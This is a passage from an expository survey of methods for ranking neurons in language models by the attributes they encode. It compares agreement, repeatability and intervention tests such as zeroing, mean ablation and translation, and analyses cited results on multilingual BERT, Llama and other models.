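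A change in agreement is also hard to attribute to one method, because a method's score can fall when the other methods change their selections. The elastic net's NeuronVote on BERT fell from 0.544 at layer 6 to 0.391 at layer 12, while PROBELESS's fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues conclude that PROBELESS is the more reliable method and suggest that the last layers contain many correlated neurons. But on the last layer of RoBERTa, Ridge had a NeuronVote of 0.510 and the elastic net had one of 0.380. The consensus there was therefore closer to a method that spreads weight over correlated neurons, but NeuronVote does not measure which selection was better.

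The choice of agreement measure can affect the conclusion too. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) studies methods that identify which training examples influenced a model's output. Methods of the same family clustered together on some measures, but on rank correlations and rank-biased overlap, only the methods that compare embeddings did. Studies of neuron rankings that report only one agreement measure may also reach conclusions that depend on that measure.

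### Repeatability and the calibrated concept profile

Repeatability is how closely a method's rankings agree when it is run again on new data or with a different random seed. Blicharz and Grunwald, for example, compare rankings of their AI-text detection neurons across folds of the data. Repeatability also helps to interpret agreement between methods. If a method's top-50 sets share only 30 neurons when the data are redrawn, sharing 28 with another method is close to the most one could expect.

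Antverg and Belinkov compared neuron rankings across languages. For grammatical number, PROBELESS's top-100 sets for Spanish and French shared 70 neurons, versus 13 expected by chance. PROBELESS was the most consistent of their three methods across languages, and GAUSSIAN was rarely consistent. This comparison is an imperfect test of repeatability because a model may use different neurons for different languages.

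*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) ranks MLP neurons by how strongly they respond to a concept and measures how much the result changes with new prompts. Wilam applied the method to elements of Python in OpenCoder-1.5B, an open code model with 147,456 MLP neurons.

The method uses three sets of generated code. For the `for` loop, set A contains loops. Set B contains the word "for" in other places, such as comments, strings and names. Set C contains ordinary code. The names, the nesting and the surrounding statements vary at rates measured in a collection of 253,398 Python files. The profile has one entry per neuron:

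$$\pi_i = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{h_{a,i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{h_{b,i}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $h$ is the activation at the concept's first word fragment, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on set C at the same kind of position. An entry of 2 means that the neuron responds to loops more strongly than to the bare word, by two of its usual standard deviations. This is a mean difference like PROBELESS's, but rescaling a neuron's activations does not change it. The 5% of neurons with the largest entries form the selected set.

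To measure noise, Wilam generates sets A and B twice, with 720 prompts per set each time, and computes two profiles. If $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between them, the noise unit is

$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}.$$

The noise unit is the distance between the two profiles after scaling both to length 1. The median similarity over 188 Python elements was 0.986, giving a noise unit of about 0.17. Wilam expresses other differences in these units. Early in training, the profile of a typical element changed by 8.56 noise units between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Changing the proportions of names, nesting and other factors in the prompts changed it by 2.34 units, so the profile depends more on the kind of code in the prompts than on the particular prompts drawn.

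Two null checks test whether the procedure produces a profile even when the sets do not really differ. One shuffles the labels A and B, and the other compares two halves of the same set. The real profile must be larger than 95% of these null profiles. All 31 elements that Wilam tested passed. Their profiles were typically 10.7 times the threshold in the first check and 12.8 times in the second.

The selected neurons are less stable than the profile as a whole. For the `for` loop, the sets from the two draws shared 87% of their neurons, even though the profiles had a similarity of 0.984. Neurons just above and below the 5% cutoff can swap ranks without changing the profile much. Wilam calculates this overlap by dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of one set, so the chance level is 5%.

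The overlap between two neuron sets is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between two draws for the same element. The sets for `for` as a loop and `for` inside a list comprehension (a compact way to build a list) shared about a quarter of their neurons. That is five times the chance level but less than a third of the 87% that two draws for the same element share.

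The noise unit leaves out the variation that new code shapes would cause, because both draws use the same eight basic shapes for each element and vary only what surrounds them, such as names and neighbouring statements. This makes the unit too small to use for confidence intervals, so Wilam computes them by resampling the shapes. Even these intervals were too narrow for 33 of the 188 elements.

Changing a detail of the method often changed the set of neurons more than drawing new prompts did. Wilam tried variants that distinguished fewer kinds of position when computing $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. Depending on the variant, the new sets shared 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original ones, and this overlap was lower than the overlap between the two prompt draws for 78 to 167 of the 169 elements compared.

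### Reliable rankings that miss encoding or use

Agreement between methods or between repeated runs measures reliability, which alone does not show that the neurons encode the attribute or that the model uses them. A method that always returned neurons 1 to 100, whatever the attribute, would be perfectly repeatable, and two such methods would agree perfectly. In the four-neuron example, LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS all rank neuron A first, and would do so again on new data, although A has no effect on the output.

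Wilam's checks catch a method that always returns the same neurons, because shuffling the labels would leave its list unchanged. But repeatability can be high even in an untrained model. Wilam computed profiles for two versions of OpenCoder with random weights, and the two draws had typical similarities of 0.710 and 0.717. The top sets shared about 28% of their neurons, more than five times the chance level. Random weights still turn different code into different activations, and the prompts in set A differ from those in set B in similar ways in both draws. Because repeatability well above chance can come from the prompts and the architecture, Wilam compares every trained model with an untrained one.

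Wilam tested whether the trained model uses the selected neurons by setting them to zero. For 16 elements whose grammar fixes the next word fragment, it measured how much more the model's prediction loss rose than when the same number of random neurons were set to zero. The median extra loss was 0.06 after 4 billion word fragments of training, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 after 2 trillion. An extra loss of 0.40 means that the probability of the correct fragment falls by about a third. The typical similarity between the two draws stayed between 0.981 and 0.989 at every trained checkpoint, and the median accuracy of linear probes was 0.998 at the first and 0.999 at the last. Repeatability and probe accuracy were therefore already near their maximum at the first of these checkpoints, when the extra loss was less than a sixth of its final value.

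## Changing the top neurons and watching the model's output

A ranking's top neurons can predict an attribute, match its labels and reappear in every rerun without affecting the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change those neurons while the model is running and check whether the output changes with respect to the attribute.

### The basic test

The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text up to the chosen layer.
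2. Overwrite the activations of the top-$k$ neurons and leave all others as they are.
3. Run the remaining layers on the altered activations.
4. Compare the output with that of an unaltered run, then repeat with a larger $k$.

This method doesn't use a probe, so the probe's quality cannot distort the result. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes the simplest version, in which researchers disable neurons in ranked order and check whether the model's performance drops more than when they disable randomly chosen neurons. The survey also covers an early attempt at targeted changes by Bau and colleagues (2019), who found neurons in a translation model that had positive values for present-tense verbs and negative values for past-tense verbs. By changing these values, they switched some translations from the present to the past tense.

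Outputs can be compared in several ways. The simplest is to check whether the model's most likely word has changed. A finer measure is the margin between two candidate words, which *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses on four open models with up to 1.7 billion parameters:

$$m = \text{logit}(c) - \text{logit}(w), \qquad \Delta(S) = m_{\text{clean}} - m_S.$$

A logit is the model's raw score for a word before it converts scores into probabilities. Here $c$ is the correct answer, $w$ is a specific wrong one, and $\Delta(S)$ is how much of the margin between their logits disappears when researchers alter the set of neurons $S$. The margin can shrink long before the answer changes, so measuring it also detects weak effects.

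### Zeroing and translation

Antverg and Belinkov applied this test to neuron rankings in the most detail. They used the same layers of multilingual BERT as in their probing experiments, but only English, Spanish and French, because they needed software that could analyse the words the model produced. They tested number and tense in all three languages and gender in Spanish and French, which made 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer. They hid no words from the model, so an unaltered run almost always reproduces the input. They altered the activations of every word in the sentence that has the attribute.

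They tried two kinds of change. Ablation sets the top-$k$ neurons to zero, which is meant to erase their information. Translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point, shifts the neurons toward another label. To turn label $z$ into label $z'$, it changes the neuron at rank $i$, for every $i$ up to $k$, to

$$h'_{\Pi_i} = h_{\Pi_i} + \alpha_i\left(q_{\Pi_i}(z') - q_{\Pi_i}(z)\right).$$

As in PROBELESS, $q(z)$ is the vector of average activations over all training words with label $z$. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ makes the step depend on rank. As Antverg, Ben-David and Belinkov explain in *IDANI* (2022), it equals a chosen number $\beta$ for the first neuron and falls on a logarithmic scale to 0 for the last of all $d$ neurons. One formula that fits this description is

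$$\alpha_i = \beta\left(1 - \frac{\ln i}{\ln d}\right).$$

With $\beta=8$ and 768 neurons, it gives the first neuron a coefficient of 8, the tenth 5.2 and the fiftieth 3.3.

Suppose the top-ranked neuron is the one that averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs. The goal is to change a past-tense verb, on which the neuron's value is 0.9, to the present tense. With $\beta=1$, translation moves the value to 0.2, the present-tense average. With $\beta=8$, it moves the value eight times as far, to −4.7, which is far below that average.

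In 2020, Gonen and colleagues used the same kind of shift to change the language of a word, but with one coefficient for all neurons. The rank-dependent version assumes that top-ranked neurons need the largest steps. This is a rough approximation, since *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that the best step varies widely between neurons, even when measured in units of each neuron's mean difference.

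### Correct lemma, wrong value

One of Antverg and Belinkov's two scores for the altered output is the error rate, the share of words that the model no longer reproduces correctly. A high error rate alone does not show that the model uses these neurons for the attribute.

The second score counts only errors of the intended kind. Let $L$ map a word to its lemma (dictionary form) and $A$ map it to its label for the attribute. An error counts if the lemma is still correct but the label is wrong:

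$$\text{CLWV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{w\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[L(\hat{w}) = L(w)\ \text{and}\ A(\hat{w}) \neq A(w)\right],$$

where $T$ contains the altered test words and $\hat{w}$ is the model's output in place of $w$. CLWV stands for "correct lemma, wrong value".

Suppose the input contains "makes" and the intervention targets tense. The output "made" counts because it has the same lemma, "make", and is in the past tense. The output "make" has the correct lemma but is still in the present tense, so it does not count. Neither does "prepared", which is in the past tense but has a different lemma.

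The difference between the error rate and CLWV is the share of words that went wrong in some other way, so it measures the lack of specificity. An ideal ranking would have a high CLWV and an error rate barely above it. Both $L$ and $A$ come from spaCy, a software package for analysing text, because nobody has labelled the model's new outputs by hand. spaCy's mistakes add some noise to the score.

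### The saturation point and the step size

As $k$ grows, CLWV rises and then levels off or falls slightly, while the error rate can keep rising. Antverg and Belinkov take this to mean that the additional neurons are mostly unrelated to the attribute and that changing them damages other information. They therefore report CLWV at the saturation point, which they define as the first point followed by two consecutive increases of less than 5% each. For example, if CLWV is 0.25, 0.33, 0.34 and 0.345 at 20, 30, 40 and 50 neurons, the saturation point is 30 neurons and the reported CLWV is 0.33. A good ranking reaches a high CLWV with few neurons.

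This rule can penalise a ranking whose curve is flat at the start. For Spanish tense in layer 2 of XLM-R, GAUSSIAN has a CLWV of 0.00 at 0 neurons, which doesn't show what happens further along the curve. The rule also compares rankings at different values of $k$, so each CLWV needs to be read alongside its $k$.

Antverg and Belinkov chose $\beta$ by trying values from 1 to 12 on separate data. CLWV was low at small values and rose at larger ones, but so did the gap between CLWV and the error rate. They settled on 8 as a compromise and used it for all rankings.

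### What happened to the output

Zeroing neurons had little effect. In most combinations, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without raising the error rate. When errors appeared, few were of the intended kind. The model mostly produced common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, mostly meaningless punctuation. The rankings did not differ clearly, and in some combinations a reversed ranking did better than the original.

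Translation worked much better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating PROBELESS's top 50 neurons gave a CLWV of 37% and an error rate of 49%, so about three-quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same neurons gave a CLWV of 0% and an error rate of 1%.

Since the neurons were identical in both tests, the weak result for zeroing does not show that the model does not use them. In the four-neuron example, zeroing neuron B has no effect because its copy C still determines the tense, but translation can push B far enough in the opposite direction to outweigh C. On a past-tense input with B and C both at 1, this takes a coefficient above 1.25. Redundancy is only one possible cause of the weak result, and other replacement values can give different results again. The error rate also changes only when the most likely word changes, so zeroing may have made the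 right word less likely without affecting the error rate.

The table shows the translation results for three attributes. Each cell gives CLWV at the saturation point, with the number of translated neurons in brackets.

| Attribute | Layer | LINEAR | GAUSSIAN | PROBELESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense | 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
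| English tense | 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number | 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender | 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender | 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

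PROBELESS has the highest CLWV for Spanish gender in every layer and for Spanish number in two of three layers. LINEAR does better on English tense, by 1 to 5 points, but needs up to twice as many neurons. PROBELESS has the highest CLWV in 19 of the 24 combinations, and LINEAR has the highest in the other five. PROBELESS also saturates with the fewest neurons in 18 combinations and ties for the fewest in two more. It is weak on specificity, because its error rate exceeds its CLWV by a relatively wide margin. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that PROBELESS also selects neurons that the model uses for other attributes.

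Some attributes were hard to change with any ranking. For English number, the best CLWV in any layer was 17%, and for French tense it was 15%.

PROBELESS's lead is smaller in other models. In XLM-R, its CLWV was higher than LINEAR's in 11 combinations, lower in eight and tied in five. GAUSSIAN came last in all 24. Antverg and Belinkov then tested three models, each trained on a single language. PROBELESS had the highest CLWV in 13 of the 24 combinations and tied for first in two.

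### How the order of the methods changed

In the probing test, GAUSSIAN's ranking was the best for small sets of neurons and LINEAR's for large ones, while PROBELESS was usually behind both. In the translation intervention on multilingual BERT, PROBELESS came first, LINEAR second and GAUSSIAN last. In *Are All Neurons Created Equal?*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, Antverg and Belinkov infer from this reversal that the information a model encodes is not the same as the information it uses.

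All three rankings beat random and reversed rankings in both the probing and the translation tests, so neurons that encode an attribute are more likely than others to affect it. However, a ranking that beats these baselines in both tests can still do better in one than in the other.

A disagreement of this kind is possible even for a single neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores coordinates of attention outputs in two ways. One score measures how much the log-probability of the correct answer $y^*$ falls when the neuron is zero:

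$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(y^*\mid x) - \log p(y^*\mid x;\, h_i \leftarrow 0)\right].$$

The other score is the mutual information between the label and the neuron's activation, with activations sorted into eight equally common ranges. This score doesn't use the model's output, so a neuron like A in the four-neuron example can score highly.

Antverg and Belinkov take GAUSSIAN's last place as further evidence that its success in the probing test may come from its classifier memorizing rather than from its ranking. Its greedy search could also explain the last place, because it tends to skip near copies of neurons it has already selected. These copies are useless to a probe, but if an intervention leaves them unchanged, they can preserve the old label in the model's output.

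The two comparisons also cover different data. The probing results come from nine languages and 13 attributes, while the translation results come from three of each. This difference could explain part of the change in order. Restricting the probing comparison to the same 24 combinations would show whether it does.

### An advantage built into translation

The formulas suggest another explanation, which Antverg and Belinkov do not discuss. Translation moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its mean values for two labels. For an attribute with two labels, PROBELESS sorts neurons by this same difference. Translation therefore moves PROBELESS's top neurons the furthest, whether or not the model relies on them more than on others.

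The total displacement of the top-$k$ set is

$$D_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\left\lvert q_{\Pi_i}(z') - q_{\Pi_i}(z)\right\rvert.$$

Suppose neurons P, Q and R have mean differences of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, and the coefficients for the first three ranks are 8, 7 and 6. PROBELESS ranks them P, Q, R. Translating only P gives a displacement of $8\times1.0=8$. Adding Q gives $8+7\times0.6=12.2$, and adding R gives $12.2+6\times0.2=13.4$. The table compares these displacements with those for every other possible order.

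| Ranking | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R (PROBELESS) | 8.0 | 12.2 | 13.4 |
| P, R, Q | 8.0 | 9.4 | 13.0 |
| Q, P, R | 4.8 | 11.8 | 13.0 |
| Q, R, P | 4.8 | 6.2 | 12.2 |
| R, P, Q | 1.6 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| R, Q, P (PROBELESS reversed) | 1.6 | 5.8 | 11.8 |

No order produces a larger total displacement than PROBELESS at any $k$, however many neurons there are. If a neuron with a smaller difference is ranked above one with a larger difference, swapping them gives the larger difference the larger coefficient, so the total cannot fall. Even when rankings contain the same neurons, as all six do at $k=3$, PROBELESS has the largest displacement because it gives larger coefficients to larger differences.

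With three or more labels, this guarantee no longer holds, because PROBELESS adds up the differences over all pairs of labels while translation uses only one pair. Suppose one neuron averages 0 on past, 0 on present and 3 on future verbs, and another averages 0, 2 and 1 on the same tenses. PROBELESS gives the first a score of 6 and the second a score of 4, but translating from past to present changes only the second neuron's value. The objection therefore applies most directly to number, gender and English tense, which have two labels each.

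A larger displacement can make a ranking look better than it is. Suppose the later layers multiply P by 1 and R by 3 and add the results to a score that decides the tense. Translating P first changes that score by $8\times1=8$, and translating R first changes it by $1.6\times3=4.8$. PROBELESS therefore does better at $k=1$, although the model is three times as sensitive to R.

The results in multilingual BERT fit this explanation in one respect. PROBELESS had a higher CLWV than the other rankings in most cases, a higher error rate, and a wider gap between the two. Antverg and Belinkov also saw a higher CLWV and a wider gap when they raised $\beta$, which increases the displacement for every ranking.

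### What the baselines rule out and what would settle it

Comparisons with random and reversed rankings do not rule out the objection that displacement alone determines the effect. In the translation tests, reversed rankings left the output unchanged, and random ones sometimes raised the error rate a little. This shows that translating any $k$ neurons with these coefficients would not produce the same result. But PROBELESS reversed has the smallest displacement at every $k$, and a random order falls between the two extremes on average, so the three rankings would be in the same order if displacement alone determined the effect.

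A suitable control would give every ranking, including random ones, the same total displacement. For each $k$, researchers would choose a common target $c$ and replace each coefficient $\alpha_i$ with $\alpha_i\,c/D_k$. If PROBELESS still had a higher CLWV, total displacement could not be the reason.

In the three-neuron example, this control reverses the result at $k=1$. With a displacement of 8 for both neurons, P changes the tense score by 8 and R changes it by 24. However, the test now measures how sensitive the model is to each neuron per unit of change, and it is more sensitive to R. In ordinary text, P differs by 1.0 between the two tenses and contributes $1.0\times1=1.0$ to the difference in the score, while R differs by 0.2 and contributes $0.2\times3=0.6$. PROBELESS is therefore right that P matters more for tense in normal operation. Both results are worth reporting, but equal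 displacement moves R by 40 times its mean difference, far outside its normal range, which makes its result harder to trust.

Studies that intervene on models without ranking neurons already use controls of this type. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added mean-difference vectors to the activations of four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to change seven behaviours, such as refusal and flattery. The controls included random vectors of equal length and vectors computed from shuffled labels. The real vectors had a substantially larger effect than either. This supports translation, which shifts activations toward a label's average, as a method, but it does not show which neurons to translate.

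Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared sets of features that a second network had learned from the activations of five language models. Removing the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first lowered the probability of the answer. Removing other features with a matched total size had almost no effect, so size alone did not explain the result. However, removing the most active features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones, so selecting features by size is hard to beat even when size does not fully explain the effect.

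Some evidence suggests that displacement does not fully explain the translation results for neurons either. English tense has two labels, so PROBELESS has the largest displacement at any given $k$. Yet LINEAR had a higher CLWV than PROBELESS in all three layers of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and the English-only BERT. The clearest case is layer 7 of XLM-R, where LINEAR reached 34% with 50 neurons and PROBELESS reached 9% with 60, even though PROBELESS moved its neurons further in total.

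The experiments in *IDANI* support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Antverg and colleagues trained a BERT model on one type of text, such as airline reviews, and used translation to help it classify another, such as film reviews. The type of text is an attribute with two labels, so the objection applies in full. Across 52 pairs of text types, with $\beta=8$ and 50 neurons, PROBELESS and LINEAR both raised performance by 0.25 points on average, even though PROBELESS's displacement was larger. But a larger shift is not always better here, because it can also damage information that the classifier needs.

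When Antverg and colleagues instead chose the best $\beta$ and $k$ for each ranking, PROBELESS did better in 47 of the 52 pairs, with an average gain of 1.77 points compared with 0.93. Larger steps or more neurons could offset LINEAR's smaller mean differences here, so displacement is less likely to explain its deficit. However, the search does not replace an equal-displacement control, because it limited $\beta$ to 10 and chose the settings by their results on the test data.

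Ablation has a similar problem, because setting a neuron to zero moves it by the size of its own activation. A neuron with a value of 5 moves ten times as far as one with a value of 0.5. In *Much Easier Said than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) disabled groups of neurons in four image classifiers and found that the neurons probes identify are only weakly related to those whose removal does damage. Selectivity combined with average activity predicted the damage better. This would be expected if the effect of zeroing a neuron depends partly on how far it moves.

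## How the choice of intervention changes the verdict

Zeroing and translation gave very different results for the same neurons. Anyone who intervenes on a model has to choose the neurons' new values, the size of the change, how many neurons to change together and which output to measure. Each choice can change which ranking scores higher or hide the effect of neurons that the model uses.

### Zero, the mean or the value on another input

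Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it can be unusual. If a neuron's activation stays between 4 and 6 in ordinary text, 0 is off-distribution, meaning that the later layers have never received it from that neuron. When the output breaks, the cause may be the unfamiliar value rather than the loss of the information the neuron carried.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) lists the main alternatives. Mean ablation sets a neuron to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation sets it to its value on a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a different subject. Optimal ablation sets it to the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

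Setting a neuron to a contrasting value replaces correct information with incorrect information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on past-tense verbs and −1 on present-tense verbs. On a past-tense verb, setting it to 0 removes the information about tense, while setting it to −1 indicates the present tense.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared three replacement values directly. They wanted to know whether models use separate neurons for language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of prompts with different correct answers and scored every MLP neuron by

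$$a_i = \left(h_i^{\text{orig}} - h_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i},$$

where $h_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $h_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $m$ is the margin between the logits of the two answers. They then changed the top 0.1% of neurons for one task while the model worked on another.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The first number in each cell is the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks from the same domain. The second is the fall on tasks from the other three domains.

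| Domain of the changed neurons | Contrasting input | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every cell, the neurons matter more for their own domain than for the others, so this conclusion does not depend on the replacement value, but the size of the effect does. For physical reasoning, the contrasting input lowers accuracy eight times as much as the mean does. The domain with the largest drop also changes, from formal reasoning with contrasting inputs and means to language with zeros.

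Li and Subramani also found stable conclusions. They studied five models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of MLP neurons, and they kept the neurons that appeared in at least half of these selections. Their necessity score compares this set with a random set of equal size:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{random set ablated}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{selected set ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact model}}}.$$

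Two gradient-based attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, ranked the neurons. With EAP-IG, necessity averaged 0.49 under both zero and mean ablation. With RelP, it averaged 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses when its own neurons are ablated than when another task's are. This gap averaged 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP under zero ablation, and 36.1 and 30.7 under mean ablation. Individual models varied more between the two ablations. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, RelP's necessity was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation.

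### Matching the intervention to the ranking

Both studies base their main conclusion on comparing sets of neurons from the same ranking method. The replacement value matters more when the comparison is between two ranking methods, because it may favor one of them.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a new way to find neurons for a particular language and compares it with LAPE, a method from 2024. LAPE measures how often a neuron is positive in each language and selects neurons that are positive mainly in one or a few. The new method compares the whole distribution of activations. For languages $k$ and $k'$ with densities $p_k$ and $p_{k'}$, it computes the overlap

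$$S(k,k') = \int \min\bigl(p_k(v),\,p_{k'}(v)\bigr)\,dv,$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no values. A neuron counts as English if its distribution on English text overlaps little with its distribution on any other language. This can include neurons that are negative on English and positive elsewhere, which LAPE would miss.

To test the selected neurons, the study replaces each one's activation with its average over the other six languages. It then measures the increase in the model's prediction loss, $\Delta L$. If $N_k$ is the set of neurons for language $k$, the selectivity ratio is

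$$\text{Sel} = \frac{\sum_k \Delta L_k(N_k)}{\sum_k \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k'\neq k}\Delta L_{k'}(N_k)}.$$

The numerator sums the damage to the target languages, and the denominator sums the average damage to the others. A high ratio means the intervention is specific.

The ratio of the loss increase on the target language to the increase on other languages is sensitive to small changes in the denominator when the denominator is close to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, intervening on the neurons that both methods selected raised the loss by 0.265 on the target language and 0.001 on the others, for a ratio of 203. Intervening on the neurons that only the new method selected raised it by 0.295 and 0.004, for a ratio of 75. Subtracting the increases instead would reverse the order, giving 0.264 for the first group and 0.291 for the second. Papers that report this ratio should therefore also report both increases.

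The study argues that averages suit its own method, which uses the full range of activations, and that zero is the natural choice for LAPE, which only considers whether an activation is positive. But the main experiments use averages for both methods, and an appendix repeats the comparison with zeros. The table gives the increase in loss on the target language for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Target language | LAPE, zero | New method, zero | LAPE, mean | New method, mean |
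|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.165 | 0.075 | 1.843 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Average of all seven | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 1.20 |

Replacing LAPE's neurons with averages did more damage than replacing them with zeros, so using averages did not put LAPE at a disadvantage. But the switch to averages increased the damage far more for the new method. Replacing its neurons did slightly less damage on average than replacing LAPE's with zeros, but twice as much with averages.

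The new method also selects fewer neurons than LAPE, 2,972 compared with 4,587, so the study reports damage per neuron. With averages as the replacement values, the new method's figure is 4.9 times LAPE's. The same calculation with the zeroing results gives 2.4 times. The choice of replacement value also changed which method did more total damage in three of 21 cases across three models and seven languages, twice in favour of the new method and once in favour of LAPE.

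Zeroing would also have biased the comparison. The new method's English neurons average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages, so setting them to zero hardly changes them on English text. A lack of damage would therefore be weak evidence about whether the model uses them. Replacing them with their average on other languages moves them by about 1.6 standard deviations.

The displacement objection to translation also applies here, because the new method selects neurons whose values differ between languages and the intervention then moves them across that difference. As a control, the study moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the loss by 0.013 on both the target language and the other languages, while moving the selected neurons raised it by 1.198 on the target language. Displacement alone therefore cannot explain the damage.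 But the control does not show how LAPE's neurons would perform if they were moved equally far, so part of the new method's lead could still come from larger displacements.

Han and colleagues' ranking also matches their main test by construction. Their score $a_i$ linearly estimates the effect of replacing a neuron's activation with its value on the contrasting prompt, and the test makes that same replacement. This is less of a concern in their case because they tested the neurons on other tasks, and because replacing activations with means or zeros gave the same pattern.

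### Neurons with backups

As with the copies B and C in the four-neuron example, ablating a neuron may have no effect because another can do its job. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B. They used ten million prompts to find groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, and tested each group on new prompts. Their tests measure how far an intervention moves the model's probabilities for the next word fragment from the original $p$ to a new distribution $q$:

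$$D_{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

This quantity, the KL divergence, is 0 when nothing changes. A group has to pass three tests:

- **Necessity:** zeroing the group gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** zeroing all other MLP neurons in the group's layers gives a divergence of at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** zeroing the group as well gives a divergence of at least 0.7.

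Shilov and colleagues include the last test because some layers hardly matter for some prompts, and any group of neurons from such layers would pass the sufficiency test. In all three tests, they leave intact a few "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts.

One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The group therefore passes the necessity and sufficiency tests by a wide margin.

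Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts. They set the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" ones. The table gives the average divergence for some subsets.

| Neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the layer-14 neuron | 0.68 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| The layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | about 0.2 |
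| All but the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| All but the layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron has the strongest effect on its own, but removing any one of the six neurons from the full group changes almost nothing. A ranking based on ablating one neuron at a time would therefore give all six nearly the same low score. Unlike B and C, these six are unequal and only partly interchangeable, so the damage grows gradually as more of them are removed.

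Other groups have much less redundancy. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Testing every subset can reveal such differences in a group of six neurons, but a top-50 set has about $10^{15}$ subsets, too many to test.

### Interventions on a probe's input

Blicharz and Grunwald also intervened on the neurons they selected, but they measured the effect on a probe. They ran BERT on texts by humans and six AI generators. For each text, they stored the 9,216 activations that BERT's twelve layers compute for a marker at the start of the input. They used one probe, with an L1 penalty, to select between 53 and 92 of these neurons. A second probe, trained on all 9,216 activations and then fixed, classified each text as human or AI.

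The first test replaced the values of the selected neurons in a human text with those from an AI text of the same genre. The second probe's prediction changed for 1.07% to 8.15% of the human texts, depending on the generator, which was 10 to 16 times as often as with random sets of equal size. When human values were put into AI texts instead, the prediction changed for 0.65% to 5.74% of texts, or 7 to 12 times as often as with random sets.

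Setting the same neurons to their means lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five generators and by 1.06 points for the sixth, Cohere. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is easy to insert but hard to erase, because many other neurons also carry it.

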